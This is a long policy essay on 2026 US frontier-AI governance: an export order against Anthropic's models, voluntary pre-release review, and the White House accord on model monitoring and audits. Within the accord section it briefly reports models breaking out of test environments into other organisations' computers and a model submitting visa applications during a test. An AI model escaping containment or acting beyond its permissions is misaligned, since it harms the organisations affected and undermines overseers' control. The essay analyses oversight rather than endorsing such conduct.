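Rozenshtein calls the authority plausible, while Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". They disagree less than it seems, because Rozenshtein thinks the government's case is good for weights, arguable for dangerous answers and "far from clear" for remote use. Most customers only use the models remotely, so the order had the weakest legal basis where it had the most effect. The government might still have won with a plausible theory, because the export law allows so little court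 review. A challenger might have had another argument under the Constitution's protection of speech.

### A dropped lawsuit and a stalled bill

A customer sued, but Anthropic did not test the theory in court. The company was already fighting the Pentagon in two courts, had filed for a stock market listing, and needed the Commerce Department's goodwill to get its models back.

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, had built Fable into its product. Some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada, so the order would have barred them from using the model even if Anthropic had been able to check every user's nationality. On 23 June the company asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", as quoted in The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*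 (2026). Although the model had been on sale for only three days, the complaint argued that AI is moving so fast that a company that falls behind during a suspension cannot catch up.

Legion dropped the suit once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion. No judge has ruled on whether using a model remotely is an export. The department can use the same theory again, and the next company to receive such a letter will know no more about its chances in court than Anthropic did.

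Congress also had little success getting answers. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, which the Office of Rep. Liccardo published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked who had done the technical evaluation, when the department first raised its concerns with Anthropic, and what would get the order lifted. Their best question was whether other public models, including those anyone can download, had the same ability, and whether the department had tested them all against one standard. The answer would have shown whether the order denied attackers anything they couldn't get from another model. The members asked for a response by 26 June, but none has become public, and Kessler's testimony covered only some of the questions.

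The House had already passed the Remote Access Security Act, by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. The bill would let the department control foreigners' use of American technology over a network if that use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie (2026). Its supporters are mostly concerned with chips. FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) argues that adversaries should not be able to use through the cloud what they are barred from acquiring physically.

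Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that the department lacks this power today. The bill is modest evidence of that, because legislators sometimes pass a bill just to remove doubt, and only one chamber has passed this one. The bureau's own published opinions are stronger evidence.

A version introduced in the Senate is narrower. According to Congress Docket's *A bill to amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018*, it covers governments, companies and people from countries such as China, and applies to rented computing infrastructure. It would probably not have authorised the June order, which also covered Canadians and concerned a finished product. The House version, which applies to any foreign person, might have authorised the order if the model itself was an item the law controls. The House bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, and in June its sponsor, Michael Lawler, also proposed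 *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, which would add it to the annual defence bill. By early December, the bill was not known to have become law by either route.

The bureau acted on chips without the bill. Morrison Foerster describes its November rule as an end-use control, so the licence requirement applies to the chips and not to their remote use. Because the chips still have to be shipped, officials did not need to claim that using a distant computer is an export. Anthropic's models never moved, so the department had no shipment to regulate in June.

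### An informant with several interests

Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and plans to invest up to $20 billion more, GeekWire reports. It also supplies Anthropic with computing power, sells Anthropic's models to cloud customers, belongs to Project Glasswing, and develops its own competing models.

Amazon's warning is more credible because it went against one of the company's largest interests. An investor loses money when the government shuts down a company's best product shortly before its stock market listing. But Amazon also stood to gain as a competitor, and as a cloud provider it had customers to protect from hackers. There is no public evidence of bad faith. Amazon told Anthropic about the flaw, and Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those of other labs, according to Herrera and Nolan.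 He may not have expected an export ban to follow.

Officials could not know which of these interests mattered most to Amazon, and did not need to, because they could test its claim. But only about a day passed between Jassy's conversation with Bessent and the 90-minute deadline. If government testers reproduced Amazon's result and compared Fable with other models in that time, nobody has published their findings.

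The episode also gives companies a new reason to look for flaws in a rival's product, if they can get it withdrawn by calling an official. This can be useful, since Anthropic could repair this flaw only because Amazon had found it. But developers may become choosier about who tests their models, and testers who value their relationship with a developer may report less. An Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that employees were joking that their company had "snitched".

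Cloud companies may soon have more opportunities to pass information to the government. On 26 June Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and John Moolenaar, a Republican, introduced the Cloud Security Act in the House. It would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, according to *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026). Cloud providers are well placed to spot misuse because they can see when an unfamiliar customer suddenly rents thousands of chips. But they also compete with some of their AI customers, and could benefit greatly from a mistaken report about one of them. Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which compete with Anthropic, are also helping to draft the jailbreak severity scale, so they will influence the ratings of future flaws in Anthropic's models.

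### The price of acting fast

The shutdown was a nuisance for most customers, since Fable had been out for only three days and Anthropic's older models stayed available. Organisations that used Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own systems lost more. The Next Web reports that Britain's AI Security Institute also lost access while it was still evaluating the models. Anthropic's foreign employees could not use Mythos 5 for two weeks. Rozenshtein warns that if such controls became normal, American labs would struggle to recruit the foreign researchers they depend on.

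The damage to trust may last longer. European officials and other allies complained about their new dependence on decisions in Washington, according to Semafor. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, cited the shutdown before the G7 summit as a warning against relying too heavily on American technology, The State of AI reports. A hospital in Toronto can cope with an outage more easily than it can plan around a supplier whose government can cut off the product in an evening without giving a reason. Investors face the same uncertainty, and Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, names it as a risk to the company's share listing.

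The case for acting quickly is that officials had a credible report of a flaw and no quick way to find out how far it went. Suppose, for illustration, that a pause costs $1 billion and a major cyberattack costs $100 billion. The pause is then worth it if it lowers the chance of an attack by more than 1 percentage point, and an official who waits for certainty will often act too late. But if attackers can get the same help from a Chinese model, the pause hardly lowers the chance of an attack, however severe the attack would be.

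This reasoning supports stopping a model for a few days while the government tests it, but it does not require an order with no end date, or one that keeps the evidence from the only company able to fix the problem. Lutnick could also have exempted Anthropic's staff on 12 June, as he did two weeks later. These changes seem unlikely to have helped an attacker.

Kessler told the House committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models", S&P Global reports. He was referring to companies that do not follow the officially voluntary scheme that President Trump set up on 2 June for sharing models with the government before release.

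## Voluntary model review and the White House accord

In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order requiring developers to report on their most powerful AI models. President Trump ended that requirement in January 2025, and since June 2026 his officials have asked the companies to cooperate voluntarily instead. A voluntary arrangement limits official power if companies are really free to refuse. But it can also let officials avoid the rules that apply when they give orders, because a court has little to review when a company has agreed to everything.

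### The reporting duty of 2023

Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government demand information from companies about the industries that support national defence. Anyone who wilfully refuses can be fined up to $10,000 or imprisoned for up to a year. Under Biden's order, developers had to tell the Commerce Department about any model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, the same threshold as in the later Diffusion Rule. They had to report their training plans, how they protected the model's weights and what their safety tests had found, but they did not need permission to release a model.

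Critics objected that Congress had passed the statute during the Korean War to get military equipment built, not to supervise software research. A company that agreed could have argued this in court, because the threshold, the statute and the penalty were public.

The department began collecting reports in early 2024 and proposed that September to make them quarterly, but it never finished the rule. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. For that reason, the law firm Lewis Brisbois calls Trump's June 2026 order a notable departure in *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* (2026).

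Trump's order departed less from Biden's other approach, which relied on voluntary promises. In 2023, leading developers promised the Biden White House that they would test their models before release. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Trump's order as a continuation of those promises with more emphasis on cybersecurity.

### The order of 2 June 2026

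Officials began intervening before the order. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department test their models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). That spring the White House also opposed Anthropic's plan to give an early version of Mythos to another 70 organisations. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that the White House cited national security but also worried, as a customer might, that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve both its existing users and the government.

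Trump was due to sign an order on model review in late May, but the White House abruptly called off the signing after inviting AI executives to the ceremony, as Lennett (2026) recounts in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) attributes the cancellation to concern that the order might hurt American competitiveness. Drafts reportedly gave the government up to 90 days with a new model, but the final order allows 30. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) notes reports that officials edited the text in response to industry concerns.

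The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* sets out the review process. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early, partly to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure such as banks and power networks.

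The 30 days cover only the period before the trusted partners get the model. The order sets no limit on how long the model may then stay with the partners, so a developer that cooperates fully could wait much longer than a month to reach its ordinary customers.

Trump's order also states that nothing in its section on model review authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials cannot cite that section as a source of licensing power, but they keep every power they have under other laws, which another clause of the order expressly preserves. So the Commerce Department did not break the order when it demanded an export licence for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ten days later.

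*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, points out that because the test is classified, developers may not know in advance whether a model will be covered, and the public cannot comment on the criteria. The government could publish the score at which a model is covered and still keep the test questions secret. There is a decent case for keeping the questions secret, because a developer could train a model to do badly on questions it had seen, and a foreign intelligence service could learn which abilities most worry the US government.

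### OpenAI's delayed release

OpenAI went through a version of this process before its design was finished. In late June the White House Offices of the National Cyber Director and of Science and Technology Policy asked the company to give its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

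About 20 companies got access to the model on 26 June. OpenAI announced that it was limiting access at the government's request and had "shared" the partners' participation with officials. Sam Altman had been blunter in a memo to staff, telling them the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to The Information.

OpenAI cooperated but said publicly that it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default", because this would keep the best tools from businesses and from people who defend computer networks, as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The company had been showing the model to the government for about a month before the partners got it. It released GPT-5.6 to everyone 13 days after that, on 9 July, so the whole process took about six weeks.

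A source said that the administration had given OpenAI its approval, but a White House official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies".

The official was probably right about the law. But Anthropic's Fable was still offline when OpenAI agreed to the limits, and two weeks earlier the Commerce Department had shown what it could do to a company that, on the government's account, refused to withdraw a model. There is no public evidence that anyone threatened OpenAI, and that example made a threat unnecessary. The official's statement may still help companies, because a lab that releases a model against officials' wishes can quote it, although it does not bind the government.

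### A framework that outsiders cannot read

The June order gave officials 60 days to design the details. A White House official told Axios that they finished by the deadline (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026), but they did not publish the result. On 4 August they went through it with industry representatives in Washington. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies attended.

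There is no official public list of the companies taking part. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among them. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reports that the White House pressed Meta in June to join, when OpenAI and Google were already submitting models.

Companies not invited to the August meeting do not know the rules. It is also unclear who can become a trusted partner and whether allied governments qualify, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to regulating such an important technology through "secret, voluntary rules". The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

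Some of the accord's contents have leaked. The Chinese journalist Gao (2026) reports in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* that officials told the companies they would not, for now, ask for tests of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. This exception is strange from a security point of view. Testing before release matters more for these models because nobody can recall one that thousands of people have already downloaded, whereas Anthropic could switch Fable off within hours. But many of the best open-weight models come from China, where American officials cannot make developers wait.

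The public also lost a source of information about the tests. Officials told the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to pause its published reviews of AI models while they implemented the June order, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The secrecy therefore protects companies' trade secrets and also shields the officials' work from criticism. Gao reports that five Democratic senators wrote to the White House before the August meeting to ask what standards it used and to complain that companies were getting shifting instructions instead of clear rules.

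### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's new official name for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which sources also list as SpaceX because the two have merged. Several of these companies had recently disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and into other organisations' computers.

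*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company should have controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use. An internal team should check that the controls work, and an outside auditor should check them independently. A committee of independent board members should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

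The June order concerns hacking ability before release, while the accord also covers biological and chemical dangers and continues to apply after a model is on sale. But the accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it only "a start". The text allows that laws might follow, but it sets no firm deadlines and no clear consequences for a company that ignores it, as *Trump administration's latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (The News International, 2026) observes.

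Deadlines came on 3 December, after the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists them:

| Part of the accord | What each company will do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Controls | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Controls | Have minimum internal standards in place | 31 January 2027 |
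| Internal team | Form it | 31 December 2026 |
| Outside audit | Hire an auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Board oversight | Aim to hold a committee meeting to review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The dates make a broken promise easier to notice, but they leave much unsettled. A company can hire its auditor a month before it has any minimum standards to audit, and the auditor has no deadline to finish. The board committees may well hold their first meetings without an audit to discuss. The White House says only that the companies "will aim to" hold these meetings, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

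The companies also choose the auditors, an arrangement that has caused problems in financial auditing. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and slightly more for advising it. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding its debts, and Congress then set up a board to inspect the auditors of listed companies. No official body yet inspects the auditors of AI models.

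### How a promise becomes compulsory

The task force that oversees the accord is made up of officials with a lot of power over the companies, so its requests are hard to treat as suggestions. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Trump unveils AI task force* that Trump put it under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. One of the vice chairs is Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who wrote the risk assessment against Anthropic.

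In October, after one of Anthropic's models submitted visa applications to the State Department during a test (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*), the task force took its first action. It told AI labs to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Asking for incident reports is reasonable, and the public would probably want officials to insist on them, but the warning is odd because the commitment is voluntary.

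Officials can also use government business to put pressure on companies. The June order has no penalty for staying out, but Levi and colleagues warn that doing so may make it harder to win federal contracts, get federal help with cybersecurity or become a trusted partner. The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic gives suppliers reason to fear worse treatment. Jessica Ji, an analyst at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Gao that companies cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides that a model is a security risk. The experience of Anthropic and OpenAI in June supports her view, though two cases in one month are limited evidence.

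Private lawsuits can also make a voluntary commitment harder to ignore. If hackers used a model to shut down a hospital and the hospital sued the developer for negligence, the court would ask whether the developer had taken reasonable care. The developer would struggle to show that it had if all its competitors had their models tested beforehand and it did not. Ropes & Gray expects voluntary schemes with wide participation to become standards for judging reasonable care.

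The accord might gain legal force in a similar way. The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, including by breaking public promises. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated an earlier FTC order about its privacy promises. An AI company that advertises its compliance with the accord and then neglects its controls could face a similar investigation. If it has sold shares to the public, as Anthropic has, investors who relied on a false claim of compliance might also sue.

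These legal routes are less worrying than the pressure from contracts and licences, because the hospital and the FTC would have to show what the company did wrong, and the company could respond. But an official who quietly passes over a company for a contract may never have to explain why.

### Why companies rarely sue

Under one of its clauses, the June order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. If officials keep a model for 50 days or let its secrets leak, the developer has to show that they broke some other law. The Administrative Procedure Act is unlikely to help, since a request for a delay is probably not a final agency action.

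A better argument comes from the Constitution. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had sent book distributors lists of books it considered unfit for young people, thanked them in advance for cooperating and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The commission argued that it had only given advice, but the Supreme Court held that its actions were censorship because people do not lightly ignore a veiled threat from an official.

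The Court applied the same principle in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). New York's chief insurance regulator had allegedly offered to treat an insurer's unrelated violations leniently if it stopped doing business with the gun lobby. The justices unanimously allowed the case to continue. Courts in such cases consider the official's tone, whether the official has power over the company, whether the company took the words as a threat, and whether they mentioned bad consequences. But an appeals court ruled in 2025 that the regulator did not have to pay damages, because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

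OpenAI would have had a weak case under these tests. The two White House offices could not ban a model, though the Commerce Department could. The request was apparently polite, nobody is known to have mentioned consequences, and OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary. OpenAI would also have had to persuade a judge that releasing an AI model is a form of speech, a question courts have not settled.

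Customers would have an even harder time in court. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social media users sued the Biden administration, claiming that its pressure had led companies to remove their posts. The Supreme Court rejected their case because they could not show that officials, rather than the companies' own policies, were responsible. A start-up that had to wait for GPT-5.6 would face the same difficulty, because OpenAI might have chosen a gradual release on its own.

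The slowness of courts also favours the government. The limits on GPT-5.6 ended after 13 days, sooner than most courts could have held a full hearing. OpenAI had little to gain from winning a case about a delay that was already over, and suing could have done it considerable harm by annoying officials who would review its next model.

### The case for speed and flexibility

Supporters of voluntary review can point out that law is slow. Officials designed the June framework in 60 days, while the Commerce Department took eighteen months to repeal most of the Diffusion Rule. Gao reports Amodei's warning that AI could go from an interesting toy to something like a country of geniuses in the years Congress might need to pass a law. Amodei favours mandatory testing, so he meant this as a reason for Congress to hurry, but the same delay is also a reason a government might want a voluntary arrangement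 until a law passes.

A flexible process can also use a better measure of danger. Biden's reporting duty depended on the amount of computation used in training, which is a rough guide at best, since developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of less computation. The NSA's test measures what a model can do, and officials can update it when attackers learn new techniques, without a year of rule-making.

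There is fairly good evidence that voluntary review is fast, but much weaker evidence that it makes models safer. The government has not published what its testers found in GPT-5.6, or any example of a serious flaw that they caught and OpenAI had missed. They may have found several, but outsiders cannot tell while the public reviews are on hold.

### Does the accord bind anyone?

Critics of the accord object that a company can break it without paying a fine. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes AI oversight more broadly, arguing that the public should not have to rely on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence".

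The record of the 2023 promises gives some reason for doubt. In 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on how well they had kept their voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. The average score was 52 per cent overall, but only 17 per cent for the promise to protect model weights. The scores relied on what companies had disclosed, as the public must, so a company with excellent but secret security would have scored badly.

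The new accord is more specific than those promises, and its December deadlines mean that anyone can check in January whether Meta has hired an auditor. It will be harder to check whether the auditor is any good, because under the accord the audit reports go to a committee of the company's own board. The companies could answer much of this criticism by publishing at least a summary of the reports.

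### Who can afford to volunteer?

Another criticism is that review favours big companies. Preparing for a classified test may require staff with security clearances. If clearances, secure computers and an outside audit cost $10 million a year, a lab with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 per cent of it on them, while a start-up with $50 million in revenue would spend 20 per cent. A start-up with enough cash for a year would also use up about a twelfth of it during a 30-day wait before its first sale.

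These figures are invented, because nobody seems to have published real ones. The direct burden on small developers may be modest so far. The June order applies only to models with advanced hacking abilities, which few small companies can build, and the accord's six signatories took on its costs voluntarily. Small companies would bear those costs too if customers or courts came to expect the same audits from everyone.

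The choice of partners may matter more. About 20 companies could use GPT-5.6 for 13 days while their competitors waited. Ropes & Gray warns that the framework could create tiers of customers this way, with some regularly getting the best models first. A cybersecurity firm that always gets new models two weeks after its rivals may lose clients, although no one has yet measured such losses. The firm also will not know how to qualify for early access as long as the selection criteria are secret.

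The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, according to Mascellino. It makes sense to involve them because they know the technology better than most officials do. But six of the largest companies in the industry have little reason to choose standards that a newcomer could meet cheaply. An expensive safety test might be necessary, or it might mostly keep competitors out, and newcomers are not at the meetings to question it.

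Gao reports that Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia have made a related argument for open-weight models, saying that restricting models too early would leave the market to a few closed developers. All three have a commercial interest in open models, and Nvidia sells chips to people who run them. The framework has benefited them so far, because a developer that publishes its weights can skip the review that OpenAI went through.

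## Why the balance shifts with politics

American policy on frontier AI has changed direction several times since January 2025. President Trump began by abolishing Biden's reporting duty, and by June 2026 his own officials were setting up tests of models before release. His government stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, agreed to them in July, allowed a much better chip in December and tightened the rules again in November 2026. Five explanations could account for such shifts, and each predicts something different:

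| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| New dangerous capabilities | Officials act soon after a model shows a new ability, and treat all comparable models alike | Looser rules while capabilities rise |
| Bargaining between the United States and China | Measures appear or vanish around trade talks, in exchange for something unrelated | A measure that survives the talks |
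| Changes of government and personal relations | Policy breaks when a new leader takes office, and officials single out critics or spare friends | Continuity between governments, or good treatment of a critic |
| Industry pressure and the wish for growth | Rules loosen after lobbying or when the economy is weak | Tighter rules over the industry's objections |
| Broad laws that make reversal cheap | Officials change course often where they need nobody's consent, and rarely where they do | Equal stability in both situations |

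Several of these explanations can be true at once, and motives are harder to establish than dates. An official's own statement or a court's finding is good evidence of a motive, while suspicious timing supports only an inference.

### More dangerous models

The review order of June 2026 fits the first explanation well. The president, the statutes and the leading companies were the same as in early 2025, when Trump wanted no such oversight, but the models had become much better at hacking. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, and within two months the White House had opposed its wider distribution and ordered a classified test of hacking ability for any developer's models. The order's stated criterion is hacking ability, so the motive is documented. According to Basu, the September accord was also Washington's response to events, in this case the most alarming series of AI safety failures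 so far.

The Cairo Review lists four events that could push the United States towards tighter state control: a model that crosses a recognised threshold of danger, a training run that officials learn about too late, military dependence on a model, and a shock such as a Chinese breakthrough. Mythos came close to the threshold. But according to the same account, officials, cloud providers and labs improvised the decision on Fable 5 because nobody had settled who was entitled to make it. The danger of the models may explain why officials acted in June, but not why Anthropic got an order with threats of criminal penalties while OpenAI got a request two weeks later.

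Rising AI capability does not explain other decisions well. The government allowed sales of the H200 in December 2025, when models were improving quickly, and it has so far exempted open-weight models from review. The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic had little to do with capability, because the dispute was about limits that Anthropic had always set on the Pentagon's use of Claude.

### Trade talks

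Governments have openly traded security measures for concessions. The United States suspended its Affiliates Rule in return for access to Chinese rare earths, and the White House listed the end of China's antitrust investigations among the results of a trade truce.

The H20 reversal of July 2025 has two documented causes. Jensen Huang had lobbied the President in person, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said publicly that the government had made the chip part of a deal over rare earth magnets. Nobody outside the White House can tell whether either cause alone would have been enough.

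China's ban on the Manus sale looks like a bargaining move if judged only by its date. Ren (2026), in *Xi Is Right to Close the Pandora's Box Manus Opened*, points out that the ban came four months after the sale and only weeks before Trump met Xi. The Takshashila Institution (2026), in *China, Meta, Manus, and the new shape of high-tech geopolitics*, asks whether Beijing timed the ban to show that it had leverage.

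Other evidence suggests a wider policy. The same Takshashila analysis reports that Beijing had told the AI companies Moonshot and StepFun, and also ByteDance, not to accept American capital without explicit approval. Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *When Chinese Tech Leaves China, Beijing Follows* reports that China's cabinet adopted its new rules on outward investment on 17 April, ten days before the ban. Officials do not usually draft such rules in ten days. If the ban had been a bargaining chip, China might have dropped it at the May summit, but Meta was still separating from Manus in June. The summit may have influenced the date of the ban, but the wish to keep AI companies Chinese better explains the decision.

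### Friends and critics of the President

The change of president explains the end of Biden's reporting duty and of his Diffusion Rule, but it explains less in other cases. The Justice Department sued Google over its search monopoly in 2020, under Trump, won under Biden, and still asked for the sale of Chrome after Trump returned. The Trump administration also imposed the H20 ban and reversed it within about three months.

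Personal relations could explain why the balance changes within one presidency. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic is the strongest example, because a court has found unlawful retaliation. The D.C. Circuit disagreed about the exclusion it reviewed, which it attributed to Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term.

Soon after Anthropic's deadline passed, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Sam Altman said that the agreement respected limits on domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, but OpenAI had accepted the language on lawful uses that Anthropic refused. Either that difference or a grudge against Anthropic could explain why officials treated the two companies differently. A grudge is a much likelier explanation for Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic, because the ban went far beyond what the Pentagon needed to replace Claude.

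Hostility was only one influence on the government's decisions. Basu calls Dario Amodei a bogeyman of Trump's movement, yet the government withdrew its order against Fable after 18 days and invited Amodei to sign the accord three months later. If it had only wanted revenge, it could have kept the model offline for longer.

Huang's resignation from Nvidia in November 2026 tests the same explanation in the opposite case. He resigned after news of an affair with a former executive of a Singapore cloud company. American officials reportedly suspected her of spying for China, which Beijing denies (*Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*, 2026). Within days the Commerce Department announced its limits on Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centres. That same day, Trump said that Huang's return to Nvidia "isn't a bad idea" (Combs, *After Jensen Huang's resignation,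 US Commerce finalises AI export rule*, 2026), so he had apparently not turned against his friend.

The scandal probably explains the timing of the rule better than its content. In January the House had voted to close the same gap. In October the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, had estimated that chips in foreign data centres could supply about a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. Officials already had a substantial reason to act, and the scandal gave them less reason to wait. PBS News' *How the Nvidia scandal heightens scrutiny of Chinese access* (2026) describes a renewed debate over whether existing controls were enough.

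Nvidia also became more cautious. Its board refused to reinstate Huang and set up a committee on national security and export controls. In *Nvidia rules out Huang's return, forms export compliance panel* (Tao and Chi, 2026), Zhang Xiaorong, who runs a research institute in Beijing, said these decisions seemed to make the company safer but might lead it to restrict itself too much.

### Lobbying and elections

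Companies influenced some decisions. Officials shortened the planned review of new models from as much as 90 days to 30 after industry raised concerns, and Huang's visits preceded both chip reversals. But companies disagree about regulation. Anthropic supports mandatory testing, while several rivals want light regulation.

Technology companies did not always lead changes in policy. Phenomenal World reports that when the White House asked for advice on its AI strategy in March 2025, no major technology company suggested that China should get leading American AI hardware. By September, executives were repeating the administration's new view that American technology should spread around the world. They may have persuaded the government in private, or waited to see which opinion was safe to express.

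The two camps also fought each other in the 2026 elections, mainly through super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, backed by OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants light national rules that override state laws. Its opponent, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. WYSU (2026), a public radio station, reports that Anthropic gave $20 million to a group related to Public First that opposes federal attempts to freeze state laws without adequate national ones.

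The biggest fight between Leading the Future and its opponents was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th District. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, who had helped write the state's AI safety law, and opposing groups spent about $19 million supporting him, according to Fortune (2026). Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who told both camps that he would not take his cues from either of them. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so his win was hardly a victory for light regulation.

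In other primaries, 25 of the first 28 candidates Leading the Future supported won, according to CNBC. This is weak evidence of the group's influence if it mostly supports candidates who were going to win anyway.

The group spent $4.8 million, its most on any competitive general election race, supporting a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina who lost on 3 November. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) also reports that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. According to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026), anger over data centres helped Democrats win control of Congress.

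The midterm defeats of candidates supported by cryptocurrency and AI groups do not prove that AI money drove voters away. According to a widely quoted result in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026), the side these groups supported had lost nine of the twelve competitive races with a known winner by the morning after the vote. The groups had spent $74.7 million on the losing side, but more than $64 million of that was cryptocurrency money in a single Ohio race. Spending also tends to go to candidates in trouble, and the President's party usually loses seats at midterms.

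The elections do little to explain the policy changes that came before them. In a Gallup survey in spring 2025, 80 per cent of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if those rules slowed development, yet the government was removing rules at the time. The ballot measures concerned local data centres and their demand for power and water, not chip exports. Lobbyists who can reach the President may not need to win elections. The new Congress could make their work harder, but it does not meet until January 2027.

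### Britain as a check

Britain faced some of the same choices, although it was not one of the two rivals and its government did not change. In January 2025 Labour ministers, in office since the previous July, replaced Marcus Bokkerink as chair of the Competition and Markets Authority with an interim chair, Doug Gurr, who had run Amazon's British business. Their motive is documented. The economy was weak, ministers had asked regulators for ideas to promote growth, and the finance minister, Rachel Reeves, said that Bokkerink was making way for somebody who shared the government's strategy.

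Critics feared that the authority would go easy on large technology companies. Its record is mixed. In October 2025, under Gurr, it gave Google a special status in search that lets the authority impose rules of conduct on the company. In 2024, before Bokkerink left, it declined to pursue Google's and Amazon's partnerships with Anthropic, so the change of chair cannot explain those decisions.

In February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would focus on serious risks such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute had studied cyber and weapons risks from the start, so this was partly a change of emphasis.

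Several explanations fit Britain's change of name equally well. More capable models had made the security risks more serious, and "security" sounded less like a burden on business than "safety" did. Three days before the change, at a summit in Paris, the American vice-president, JD Vance, had attacked excessive regulation of AI, and Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the final declaration. The American government dropped "safety" from the name of its own institute that June. Britain may have wanted to please Washington, but its ministers did not give that as a reason.

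The British case therefore weakens any explanation that requires a trade war or a new president. Concern about growth was enough for the government to change the leadership of the competition authority, and the law made this easy because ministers appoint the chair.

### What the word "security" does

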